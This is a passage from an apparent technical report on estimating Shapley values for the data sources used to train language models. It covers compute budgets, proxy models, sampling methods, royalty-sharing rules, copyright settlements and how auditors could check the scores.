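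Leverage SHAP, a regression method, needs far fewer training runs for its accuracy guarantee. The number of coalitions is on the order of n log n, or about 7,000 for 1,000 sources if the constant is 1. But the guarantee depends on how well the scores can be explained by assigning each source a fixed number of points, and this explains them badly when returns diminish strongly. On the square-root curve, the error formula from Liu and colleagues gives a standard error of about 0.02 for 7,000 coalitions, which is more than 20 times the value of a source. Using the same 7,000 runs for seven random orders would give an error of about 0.004, which is also far too large.

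Most of the regression's error comes from the size of the coalition, not from which sources are in it. A developer can remove much of this error by first subtracting the average score for each size, as some regression-adjusted methods do. With 1,000 identical sources, this would remove all of it. With real sources, the remaining error depends on how much they differ and interact. So n log n is a reasonable starting budget, but it doesn't guarantee useful values.

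### Grouping sources

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to group sources so that there are fewer players. If the developer sorts 1,000 equal sources on the square-root curve into 50 groups of 20, each group is worth about 0.019. Estimating one group's value with a standard error of 10% takes about 3,200 orders of the 50 groups, or 156,000 runs. Estimating one original source's value with the same precision takes about 12,300 orders of the 1,000 sources, or 12 million runs.

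The developer then has to divide each group's value among its members. The Owen value would do this, but each order still takes about 1,000 runs if every source is added separately. To keep the number of runs low, the developer has to use a simpler rule inside the groups, such as dividing by number of tokens, or examine the members of only the groups that matter. Dividing by tokens is reasonable for interchangeable news sites but works badly if one member of the group supplied most of the benefit.

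Valuing each document and then adding up the values for each source can give different results from valuing the sources directly. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two documents, x and y, that are useful only together. One owner has x, a second has y, and a third has two copies of y. If the owners are the players, their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as with the gloves. If the documents are the players, x gets 3/4 and each copy of y gets 1/12, so the third owner receives twice as much as the second, even though the extra copy adds nothing.

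### When only a few sources matter

If most sources have no effect on the result, the developer can search for the few that do. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, do this in four steps:

1. Pick an inclusion rate at random from a short list, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
2. Include each source with that probability, and train a model on the result.
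3. Repeat this for many random coalitions.
4. Fit a LASSO regression, which sets most sources' effects to zero unless the scores give good evidence against it.

"Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments" proves that the number of models trained needs to grow only like k log n, where n is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. The method estimates an average marginal effect, a semivalue that differs from the Shapley value because it uses only a few fixed inclusion rates.

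Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, which they divided into 5,025 sources by web address. They added a watermark to 100 images in five of the sources so that the model would misclassify any picture with that watermark. Then they used 739 models to try to trace these mistakes back to the five sources. Every source the method picked out was one of the five, and on average it found 78% of them.

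In another test, the sources were 3,578 people who had each supplied handwritten characters, and ten were corrupt. With about 1,900 models, the method found 79% of the corrupt sources and flagged no clean ones. When Lin and colleagues instead included each source with a probability of 50%, as the Banzhaf value does, the method found only 8%. A random half of the data presumably contains several corrupt sources, so adding one more makes little difference. The drop is good evidence for sampling a wide range of coalition sizes when there are thousands of sources.

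The same approach can search groups first, then look for individual sources only inside the suspicious groups. Lin and colleagues sorted about 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups and planted bad reviews in two of them. With 1,500 models, they found about 60% of the reviewers responsible, while the ungrouped method had found none with that many.

These tests suit the method because they involve a handful of corrupted sources and one kind of mistake. Overall performance on ordinary text, by contrast, probably depends a little on each of thousands of sources. If all 5,025 ImageNet sources had mattered, the rule Lin and colleagues used to set the number of models would have required about 740,000 instead of 739. The method is therefore promising for tracing an error to its source, but much less so for dividing a licensing budget.

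### Reusing models when each test item depends on different sources

A source can matter overall and still be irrelevant to most test items. Yang and colleagues define a test item's support set as the training data that can affect the model's answer to it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels an item using the most similar training examples, so those examples form the item's support set. Training data outside the support set gets a value of zero for that item.

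If a test question depends on only 10 of 1,000 sources, the developer has to score 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a second question also depends on 10 sources and shares six of them with the first, the two questions have 2⁶ = 64 coalitions in common. The developer trains a model on each shared coalition once and uses it for both questions, so the two questions require 1,984 models in total. Yang and colleagues prove that any exact method must train a model on each distinct coalition at least once. When a question depends on more sources, they sample coalitions and reuse the models in the same way.

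With a nearest-neighbour classifier, sampling ordinary random orders needed 1,126 million trainings to converge. Restricting the orders to support sets reduced this to 9 million, and reusing models reduced it to 0.9 million. The players were single training examples. Such counts were possible because a nearest-neighbour model takes very little computation to "train".

The local value is only an approximation if an example outside the support set affects the answer. Yang and colleagues show that, under a stability assumption, the error is at most half the total strength of these outside effects, because an outside example comes before the one being valued in only half of all random orders. The local values had a correlation of 0.84 with ordinary Shapley values for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but 0.52 for a graph neural network, a model that learns from linked items such as papers that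 cite each other. When they chose the network's support sets with a different type of model, the correlation fell to about 0.1.

For deep networks, they suggest using the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the test item, but they didn't test this on a language model. It seems risky for language models, because one trained only on the ten sources relevant to a legal question might never learn to write a sentence. A developer could include a large body of general text in every coalition, but those sources would then get no credit.

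### The DU-Shapley shortcut

Garrido-Lucero and colleagues replace random coalitions of sources with random samples of documents. To see what source i adds to a coalition of k others, they pool the documents from all the other sources and draw as many as k average sources would contain. They train one model on this sample and another on the sample plus source i, and average the differences over all the sizes:

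DU-Shapley value of i = (1/n) × the sum, for k from 0 to n − 1, of [ v(sample of size k × d̄, plus source i) − v(sample of size k × d̄) ]

In this formula, d̄ is the average size of the other sources. With 1,000 sources, one sample at each subset size gives 1,000 differences per source and a million in total. Computing them takes up to two million training runs, which is far fewer than 79 million but about 30 times as many as 64 random orders need.

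The shortcut works well if sources are similar in size and the score depends mainly on the amount of data. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues prove that if every source has the same kind of data, the error shrinks roughly like (log n)/n, with a constant that grows when sizes are very uneven. But the Shapley value may itself shrink like (log n)/n, in which case the error might not shrink as a percentage of the value. Tamine and colleagues later proved that, under their assumptions, the percentage error also goes to zero.

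However, mixing documents from every source can give duplicates too little credit. Suppose two identical news archives are among 1,000 otherwise unrelated sources. Having one or both adds 40 points in total, and a random fraction f of one adds 40√f. In a true coalition, the other archive is either entirely present or absent, with equal probability, so each archive has a Shapley value of 20. A DU-Shapley sample almost always contains part of the other archive, and just a quarter of it supplies 20 of the 40 points. Averaged over all sample sizes, each archive gets about 13.3 points, and the remaining 13.3 of the 40 go to neither.

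Garrido-Lucero and colleagues compared DU-Shapley with exact Shapley values for 10 and 20 data owners, using simple models trained very briefly. For census data split among 20 owners, its mean squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.004 for random orders and 0.002 for orders paired with their reverses. They could not compute exact values for 100 owners, where they used small neural networks that classified text or images, so they tested how well the estimates identified mislabelled data and predicted the effect of adding or removing owners. DU-Shapley did about as well as the standard sampling method or better.

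### The largest numbers of sources so far

The 5,025 ImageNet sources appear to be the largest set with reported values based on retraining. But Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an existing image classifier for each coalition instead of training a new one, and they estimated average marginal effects, not Shapley values. Their Shapley value estimates used simulated data and a small set of handwritten digits.

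| Study | Sources | Models trained | Type of model | Value estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues | 7 languages | 127 | Language model with 50 million parameters, from scratch | Exact Shapley |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 US states | Up to 10,000 | Small model for census data | Sampled Shapley |
| Garrido-Lucero and colleagues | 100 data owners | Not stated | Small text and image classifiers | DU-Shapley |
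| Lin and colleagues | 3,578 writers | About 1,900 | Small image classifier, from scratch | Average marginal effect |
| Lin and colleagues | 5,025 web addresses | 739 | Image classifier, fine-tuned | Average marginal effect |

The numbers are much smaller for language models. Cao and colleagues would have had to train 1,023 models to value ten languages, so they switched to In-Run Data Shapley. Tamine and colleagues trained only one model for each of their nine sources of preference data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) values individual examples used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and says this matches the largest scale in research on making Data Shapley more efficient. It uses an approximation that avoids retraining the model for each coalition.

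No published study seems to have come close to computing Shapley values for thousands of sources by retraining a frontier language model. Developers don't publish a count of their sources, but a web crawl alone can cover millions of websites. The 79 million runs calculated above for just 1,000 sources are about 100,000 times the number of models Lin and colleagues used for ImageNet. Each of their runs was also only a brief fine-tuning of an image classifier.

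## Can small training runs stand in for a frontier model?

A developer who can't train a frontier model on thousands of coalitions can instead train a small model on each one and assume that each source affects both models in much the same way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at frontier companies routinely use such proxy models to choose training data. Estimating Shapley values requires a more accurate proxy, because it has to reproduce the effect of one source among thousands.

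### The compute budget

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶.

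Suppose the full model takes 10²⁶ FLOPs and the developer wants utilities for 2,000 coalitions. If each proxy takes 1/370 of the full compute, the 2,000 runs cost as much as 5.4 full training runs. At 1/10,000, they cost 0.2 of one. The table adds the larger budgets worked out earlier for 1,000 sources, with costs in full training runs:

| Coalition runs | Proxies at 1/370 | Proxies at 1/10,000 | Proxies at 1/100,000 |
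| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 7,000 (n log n) | 19 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 (64 random orders) | 173 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 79 million (79,000 random orders) | 214,000 | 7,900 | 790 |

Proxies can therefore make a few thousand coalitions affordable, but not 79,000 random orders.

Proxies at these ratios would still be large by research standards. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 1/370 of 10²⁶ FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 47 billion parameters, and 1/10,000 is enough for one with about 9 billion. Most experiments on proxies stop at about 1 billion parameters. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on attribution, used 256 subsets of the training data at each of four model sizes, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters. Even if each subset had as many tokens as the full training set, 256 runs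 at that size would take about 0.04% of 10²⁶ FLOPs.

### How closely a proxy has to match

A proxy's scores don't have to equal the large model's. Suppose a straight line relates the two for every coalition except the empty one, which scores zero in both:

v_large(S) = a + b × v_small(S)

By linearity, each source's Shapley value in the large model is then b times its value in the small one, plus a/n. If b is positive, the sources rank in the same order in both models. A few large runs would be enough to estimate a and b.

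Two models can rank the coalitions in the same order and still divide the credit differently. In the earlier two-source example, A scored 50 points, B scored 30 and both together scored 70, which gave A 64% of the credit. Suppose a larger model scores 80 with A, 20 with B and 100 with both. The coalitions are in the same order, but A now gets 80% of the credit. With three or more sources, even the ranking of sources by credit can change. Much of the evidence on proxies concerns rankings of datasets, so it is weaker support for using proxies to estimate Shapley values.

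### Agreement across a 370-fold gap

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested something closer to the straight line. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came directly from existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and the other four were chosen using data-selection methods. The largest models took 370 times as much compute as the smallest.

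For each of six tests, they compared the small and large models' losses across the ten training sets. The table gives the results for proxies with 57 million parameters, which took 1/175 as much compute as the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a straight-line fit on the small model's loss explains.

| Test | Material | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | Web text | 0.99 |
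| HellaSwag | Endings for everyday descriptions | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Text from many kinds of source | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

At 370 times less compute, the small models' losses still agreed well with the large model's on four of the tests, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Some small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and COPA, another test of common sense, but were still informative because their losses closely tracked the large model's.

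These correlations are high, but the ten training sets differed enormously. A model trained only on scientific papers will do worse on some tests than one trained on web pages, whatever its size. Two coalitions that differ by one source in a thousand are nearly identical. Even an R² of 0.99 leaves errors about a tenth as large as the typical spread between training sets, which could easily hide the effect of one source.

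The study's 760-million-parameter model also took only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train by the usual formula, less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ for a frontier model. Agreement between two small models is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a 47-billion-parameter proxy would match a frontier model.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to estimate how much individual training images affected an image classifier. Proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the classifier did almost as well as the classifier itself, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21, respectively, between predicted and actual results after retraining. But even the classifier's own estimates were weak, so the proxies had little accuracy to lose. When they used proxies to select training text, the selected data beat random data at every proxy size, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the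 target model's compute.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that influence rankings from a 1-billion-parameter model could pick out useful training examples for substantially larger models. These rankings sometimes worked better than the larger model's own and sometimes worse, and nobody yet knows why.

### Choosing between datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of whether small models can be used to pick the right dataset. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the small models' results predicted which collection would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

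Comparing models with 150 million parameters, which took roughly 2% of the target's compute, correctly identified the better of two data collections about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of these were leave-one-out comparisons, because the collections included versions of the same dataset without its code, its Reddit posts or another part. But most of the 300 pairs differed by much more than one source, so the 80% is probably too optimistic for individual sources.

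How well small models predicted the target's results depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small models gave useful predictions with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the target itself. Small models can't solve most programming problems, so comparing their accuracy on two programming tests was useless. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, about 80% of the comparisons were correct. With measures of this kind, five benchmarks were more than 80% predictable at 1/10,000 of the target's compute, but predictions for two mathematics tests stayed close to chance.

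The learning rate can also change which dataset gives better results. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and, separately, on a more strictly deduplicated version. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

They explain this with the slope and curvature terms that also appear in In-Run Data Shapley. Suppose one training step on the first dataset lowers the loss by 10η − 40η², where η is the learning rate, and one step on the second lowers it by 8η − 10η². At η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.096 compared with 0.079. At η = 0.1, the curvature terms matter more, and the second dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.7 compared with 0.6.

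Wang, Wu and colleagues compared 23 datasets, six of which were versions of a public collection, each with one part left out. They tuned the settings of each large target model to suit its data, as engineers normally do. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models' results and the large models' results across the datasets was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 when they trained the small models at less than about a third of the standard rate. They recommend going lower still, to between a tenth and a hundredth of the standard rate.

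Making the small model learn very slowly improves dataset comparisons for little extra compute, but it may be a poor choice for estimating Shapley values. Such a model may not learn enough from one news archive to make a second one redundant. It could then rank datasets correctly while giving too much credit to sources that can replace each other. The experiments also used each document only once, whereas developers may repeat small, valuable sources.

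### Sources whose value changes with model size

Developers also use proxies to set the proportions of a training mixture. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained small proxy models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of web topics. The rank correlation between the two groups' scores was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters, but about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million.

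*RegMix* (2024) recommends starting with 1-million-parameter proxies. In its comparison, 512 of these led to a mixture about as good for a 7-billion-parameter model as the one found with 128 proxies a thousand times larger (63.3% and 62.9% on HellaSwag, for example). The two findings are compatible if many mixtures perform almost equally well. A rough ranking is then enough to find a good mixture, but dividing credit requires more accuracy.

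Chen and colleagues also found that the number of proxy runs needed to find a good mixture grows in proportion to the number of parts. Their method uses three runs per part plus three more, which would be 3,003 runs for 1,000 sources. They tried at most 64 parts, and their formula predicts the effect of changing proportions, so it would need further testing before anyone used it to score coalitions that leave out hundreds of sources.

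The best data mixture can change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. If Shapley values shift in the same direction, values computed on small proxies will be too low for encyclopaedias and too high for code repositories.

A likely reason is that small models can store fewer facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found that knowledge can appear abruptly as a model grows or as the source of that knowledge takes up more of the training mixture. How often facts must appear before a model learns them depends on the model's size. A proxy might therefore learn almost nothing from a small archive of local history that a frontier model would absorb, and the archive would get a value near zero.

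The effect of repeating data also depends on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better when trained on a Wikipedia-based source 36 times than 24 times. For an 80-million-parameter model, less than three times as large, 24 was clearly better.

A developer can try to correct for size by training proxies at several scales. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and used it to predict the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters. That mixture beat the one that was best for a 200-million-parameter model. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes methods that use Gaussian processes to combine results from models of several sizes. The same idea could work for coalitions, with thousands of small runs and a few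 dozen larger ones.

However, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

### Seed noise

Suppose a source is worth 0.1% of the full model's utility, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2%. The difference between one run with the source and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.2% × √2, or 0.28%, nearly three times the effect. To measure the source's marginal contribution with a standard error of 0.01%, a tenth of its value, the developer needs

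number of pairs = 2 × 0.2² / 0.01² = 800

That is 1,600 runs for one source and one coalition. To estimate leave-one-out values for 1,000 such sources, the developer would need about 426,000 runs in total, even if it reused the runs on the full training set for every source.

Giving both models in a pair the same starting parameters and data order can reduce the number of pairs needed. If this made the noise in their scores correlate at 0.9, 80 pairs would be enough instead of 800. But small changes to the data can make two long training runs diverge from each other, so the reduction may be much smaller in practice.

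Regression over many coalitions spreads the burden better, because all 1,000 sources share every run. Suppose the developer includes each source in each coalition with probability 1/2, and the sources' contributions simply add up. With M runs and n sources, the standard error of each contribution is then approximately

2 × 0.2% / √(M − n)

About 2,600 runs would bring this down to 0.01% for all 1,000 sources together. If each run used 1/10,000 of the compute of a full training run, together they would use about a quarter of that compute.

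Interactions between sources make this harder, because any variation the regression doesn't fit adds noise to its estimates. If interactions change a typical coalition's score by 1%, the developer needs about 43,000 runs for the same precision. Including each source half the time would also give Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values.

The noise may be much higher than 0.2%. For some datasets in *DataDecide*, accuracy on most tests varied between 1-billion-parameter runs by as much as 2 percentage points. Ten times the noise would raise the number of pairs needed from 800 to 80,000. Choosing a better test can help more than adding questions. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), 1,000 questions from ARC Easy predicted the better dataset more reliably than MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than ten times as many questions.

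### Abilities that proxies lack

More small runs reduce seed noise, but they don't correct a consistent difference between small and large models. If only a large model can combine two sources, the interaction won't appear in small runs, however many are done.

Suppose physics textbooks and worked problems each add 10 points to a small proxy model's score, a news archive adds 20, and the three don't interact. The news archive gets half the credit. In a large model, the textbooks and worked problems might each add 20 points alone but 100 together, because the combination lets the model solve new problems. If the news archive still adds 20, its share falls to 17%, and the textbooks and worked problems get 42% each instead of 25%.

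How often this happens depends partly on the test. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an argument that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because researchers score answers as simply right or wrong. Measuring the loss may reveal gradual improvement in models that are still too small to answer correctly, as on HellaSwag. In the mathematics results in *DataDecide*, though, even the finer measures from small models didn't predict which datasets would lead to more correct answers in the larger models.

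Reinforcement learning is a further problem. It comes after pretraining, so it does not affect pretraining loss, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. A Shapley value based on pretraining loss would divide almost the same total for all three models and miss the later gains.

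A proxy that is only pretrained could also give the wrong shares to the pretraining sources. A collection of worked proofs might barely change the loss on ordinary text but make the model much better at learning from mathematical exercises later. To capture that effect, the developer would have to put every proxy through reinforcement learning as well, which raises the cost of each run. Even that might not work, because a small model that fails nearly every exercise gets almost no reward to learn from.

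## Using contribution scores for payment, courts and disclosure

The right score and the accuracy it needs depend on its use. A leave-one-out value is the right score for a decision about one licence, while dividing a fixed royalty fund requires shares that add up to the total. A court may need neither, since much of copyright law concerns harm to the owner rather than benefit to the model.

### Dividing a royalty pool

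*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a payment rule called the Shapley royalty share. The players are copyright owners, and each owner's entire collection counts as one source. A baseline model trained on data that nobody has to pay for serves as the empty coalition. To score a coalition of owners, the developer trains the baseline further on their data.

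The utility concerns a single output, such as a picture that a customer has just paid for:

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

Here x is the output, p_S(x) is the probability that the model trained on coalition S would produce x from the same prompt, and p_∅(x) is the same probability for the baseline. With base-2 logarithms, the utility is in bits, and each doubling of p_S(x) adds one bit.

Suppose the baseline has a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing a certain sentence. Owner A's data raises this to 1 in 64, owner B's to 1 in 256, and both together to 1 in 32. A alone adds 4 bits, B alone adds 2, and the two together add 5. Their Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, so A receives 70 cents of every dollar paid to owners and B receives 30. The rule counts any negative Shapley value as zero.

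Wang, Deng and colleagues tried this on small groups of owners. The owners were four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt) in one test and four brands in another. The researchers trained an image generator on different combinations of the four collections, and the largest share went to the painter or brand whose work the generated picture most resembled. For text, they treated five sections of the Pile as the owners and used a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on web pages, as the baseline. When the output was a medical abstract, the section of PubMed abstracts had the highest value, followed by the full medical papers in PubMed Central.

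These tests show that the shares follow relevance, but they are fairly easy to pass, since a simple comparison of styles would probably have picked the same painter. The paper supports its case against leave-one-out with an argument about duplicated data, but no experiment. The image generator also started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge collection of web images that presumably included famous paintings. The baseline may therefore have been able to imitate Van Gogh before the experiment began.

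When Shapley values are divided by their total to give shares, owners can split a full payment for an output to which their data added very little. For example, when the researchers asked for a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, which none of the four brands had supplied, the shares came out nearly equal. The researchers see this as a sign that the rule doesn't favour anyone unfairly. Dividing by the total also breaks linearity, as rescaling leave-one-out values does, and weakens the argument from efficiency, because any set of positive scores adds up to 100% after this step. Wang, Deng and colleagues accept the point about efficiency and suggest that another semivalue might work equally well.

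A developer with millions of sales a day would calculate shares for a sample of outputs and apply the average to its total revenue. This works only if price and share are unrelated. Suppose 90 of every 100 outputs are casual chats sold for a cent each, and ten are legal memos sold for a dollar each. If a legal publisher deserves all the credit for the memos and none for the chats, its average share is 10%, which would give it $1.09 of the $10.90 in revenue, even though the memos brought in $10. The developer can avoid this error by weighting each sampled output by its price.

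The choice of measure can greatly change how much each data owner is paid. For example, a developer might set aside $70 million, or $1 million for each point of the model's score, for the owners of the two near-duplicate news archives, A and B, and the collection of scientific papers, C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Not paid out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $30 million | $40 million |
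| Leave-one-out, rescaled | $0 | $0 | $70 million | $0 |
| Shapley value | $21.7 million | $21.7 million | $26.7 million | $0 |
| Equal shares | $23.3 million | $23.3 million | $23.3 million | $0 |

The two news publishers together get $43.3 million under the Shapley value and nothing under leave-one-out. Equal shares require no training runs and come within about $3.3 million of the Shapley value for every owner, but only because these three sources are worth similar amounts.

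### Paying without measuring contribution

The largest payment to authors so far used equal shares. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The Authors Guild explains that every title earns the same amount after fees and costs. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the lawyers' fees are about $101.5 million, which leaves roughly $2,900 per book before other costs.

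A flat rate makes sense for this case because the claim was about copying, and pirating a forgotten novel is the same kind of infringement as pirating a bestseller. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies from two online libraries. The judge accepted the settlement total because a trial would have been risky and settling brought prompt closure, not because the amount matched the books' value to the model.

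The flat rate breaks the null-player axiom, since a book that contributed nothing to the model earns as much as any other. But it is hard to game by copying, because the parties counted titles rather than copies. About 500,000 titles were left after they removed duplicates and ineligible works. Authors and publishers generally split each payment equally, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) attributes to a common clause in publishing contracts about money recovered in copyright suits. Many authors resent the equal split because they feel they suffered most of the harm.

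Open Future, a European policy organisation, wants a permanent fund instead. Under the plan in its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from it. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt their publicly available work out of training, although they could still put it behind a paywall and license it. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed portion for authors and performers. A fixed part would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

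Open Future argues that individual licences can't cover most of the content in a training set. Existing deals are between the largest developers and the largest owners, and they leave out small creators and small developers. A levy sets the total payment without a utility function, but collecting societies still have to divide it, and Open Future doesn't specify the size of the shares. Contribution scores could help set them. A dozen broad categories, such as news, fiction and reference works, form only 4,096 coalitions, few enough to evaluate with small proxy models.

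The economist Joshua Gans would pay for harm instead. In Gans's *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, developers can train on anything, and a creator who later loses business to the model can claim

lost profits = profits if the AI had not existed − actual profits

Suppose a recipe site earned $100,000 a year before chatbots and now earns $60,000. Under Gans's approach, it can claim the $40,000 it lost, whether its recipes were essential to the model or redundant. A publisher whose archive greatly improved the model but who lost no readers gets nothing. Gans argues that copyright exists to keep people creating, and a creator who is no worse off has the same incentive as before.

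Gans developed the idea in an October 2026 essay, "Permission to Learn", which Brinsa (2026) criticises at length in *Involuntary Credit*. Only losses above some threshold would qualify, and creators would have to pay for the expert evidence themselves, possibly out of income the AI has already reduced. Gans admits that small creators may struggle to collect. The scheme would also need new legislation, so Brinsa worries that a court might allow free training while Congress never creates the compensation. These objections are serious, and proving what a site would have earned without AI could also be as contentious as any Shapley calculation, though it doesn't require training a model.

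### Bargaining over a single source

The leave-one-out value is enough when a developer buys or drops one source and keeps the rest. If several sources will be added or removed together, the relevant figure is the loss from removing the whole group, as when a publisher sells its titles only as a package or a court orders a developer to delete every pirated book. In the example, removing archive A alone loses no points, but removing both archives loses 50.

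This difference puts sellers of substitutes in a weak position. Suppose the developer already has the scientific papers and wants news. Either archive would add 50 points, worth $50 million at a million dollars a point. If A's owner asks for $30 million, B's owner can ask for $25 million, and A's owner can then go lower. The price falls until one owner would rather not sell, and the other makes the deal. If the owners sold jointly, they could ask for up to $50 million.

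Sellers have the advantage when their data sources are complements. The owners of the photographs and the captions can each hold out for most of the $100 million that the two are worth together, so the deal may collapse. A joint licence would help the developer in this case, but it would help the sellers in the case of the two archives.

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes something close to the substitutes problem. When an AI model is trained on a huge amount of content, he writes, each piece has little value by itself, but training would suffer if none of it were available. He assumes that developers and owners can't negotiate at this scale because there are too many deals to make. Whether full copyright or none is better then depends on how much AI harms creators and how much the content matters for training. In his model, compensation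 after the event can do better than either, but he assumes that everyone learns the harm to each creator at no cost, which removes the main practical difficulty.

Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, would rather give owners an exclusive right over training, with fees set by the market. That would help a publisher with unique material. News sites with the same stories would still have to license their work together to get a good price, and competitors who agree on a price may face antitrust challenges.

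Owners and developers also have to agree on what share of the revenue goes to data. Wang, Deng and colleagues note that the developer usually decides this. They suggest calculating it instead, by adding the developer as another player and giving every coalition without the developer a score of zero. In their tests, the developer's share was much larger than any owner's.

When there are many owners, the developer can receive nearly all of the total. On the square-root curve used earlier for 1,000 equal sources, the developer would receive about 97% and the owners would share the other 3%, because every owner needs the developer, who can usually do without most of them. If all 1,000 owners acted as one body, there would be just two players, each useless without the other, and the owners would get half. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whether the owners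 count as one party or a thousand before the Shapley value can be used to determine what the data is worth to a developer.

### Fair use and damages

US courts have not yet needed to choose between these measures. In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan was due to consider whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of the books and articles they trained on, in a group of cases that includes the New York Times' lawsuit. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, while the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that strong markets for training licences already exist.

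Contribution scores can't resolve this disagreement. Whether a licensing market exists depends on the deals people make, and whether a model harms a book's sales depends on what readers do with its output. The order in Kadrey v. Meta likewise depended on evidence of market harm.

The scores could matter more for damages, because an owner who claims a share of the developer's profits must offer some evidence that the infringement helped cause them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) notes that this is probably difficult for any single book among many millions. The blog predicted that the authors suing Anthropic would ask for statutory damages, which run up to $150,000 per work and require no proof of profit.

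A class of authors could make a stronger case by testing what happens when all their books are removed together, because removing several hundred thousand books could have a large effect even if removing one does not. The National Library of Norway made this kind of comparison by training models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. Such a comparison could support a total payment for the class, subject to the usual doubts about proxy models. The court could then divide the money using Shapley values for broad groups of books, or pay the same amount for every title.

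### What outsiders can check

An owner paid according to contribution scores has little reason to trust scores that only the developer can produce. To reproduce them, an outsider would need a list of the sources with their owners and sizes, the training code and settings, and enough computing power to train models on chosen coalitions. The owner and the developer would also have to agree on the utility, including the test data and scoring method.

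Checking a sample of the coalition scores would take much less computation than recomputing them all. The developer could give an auditor a fixed record of every score, and the auditor could pick some at random and have the models behind them retrained. If 5% of the scores were false, checking 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false score. Small alterations would be hard to detect because scores also vary with the random seed used in training, and the auditor would still have to trust the developer's list of sources.

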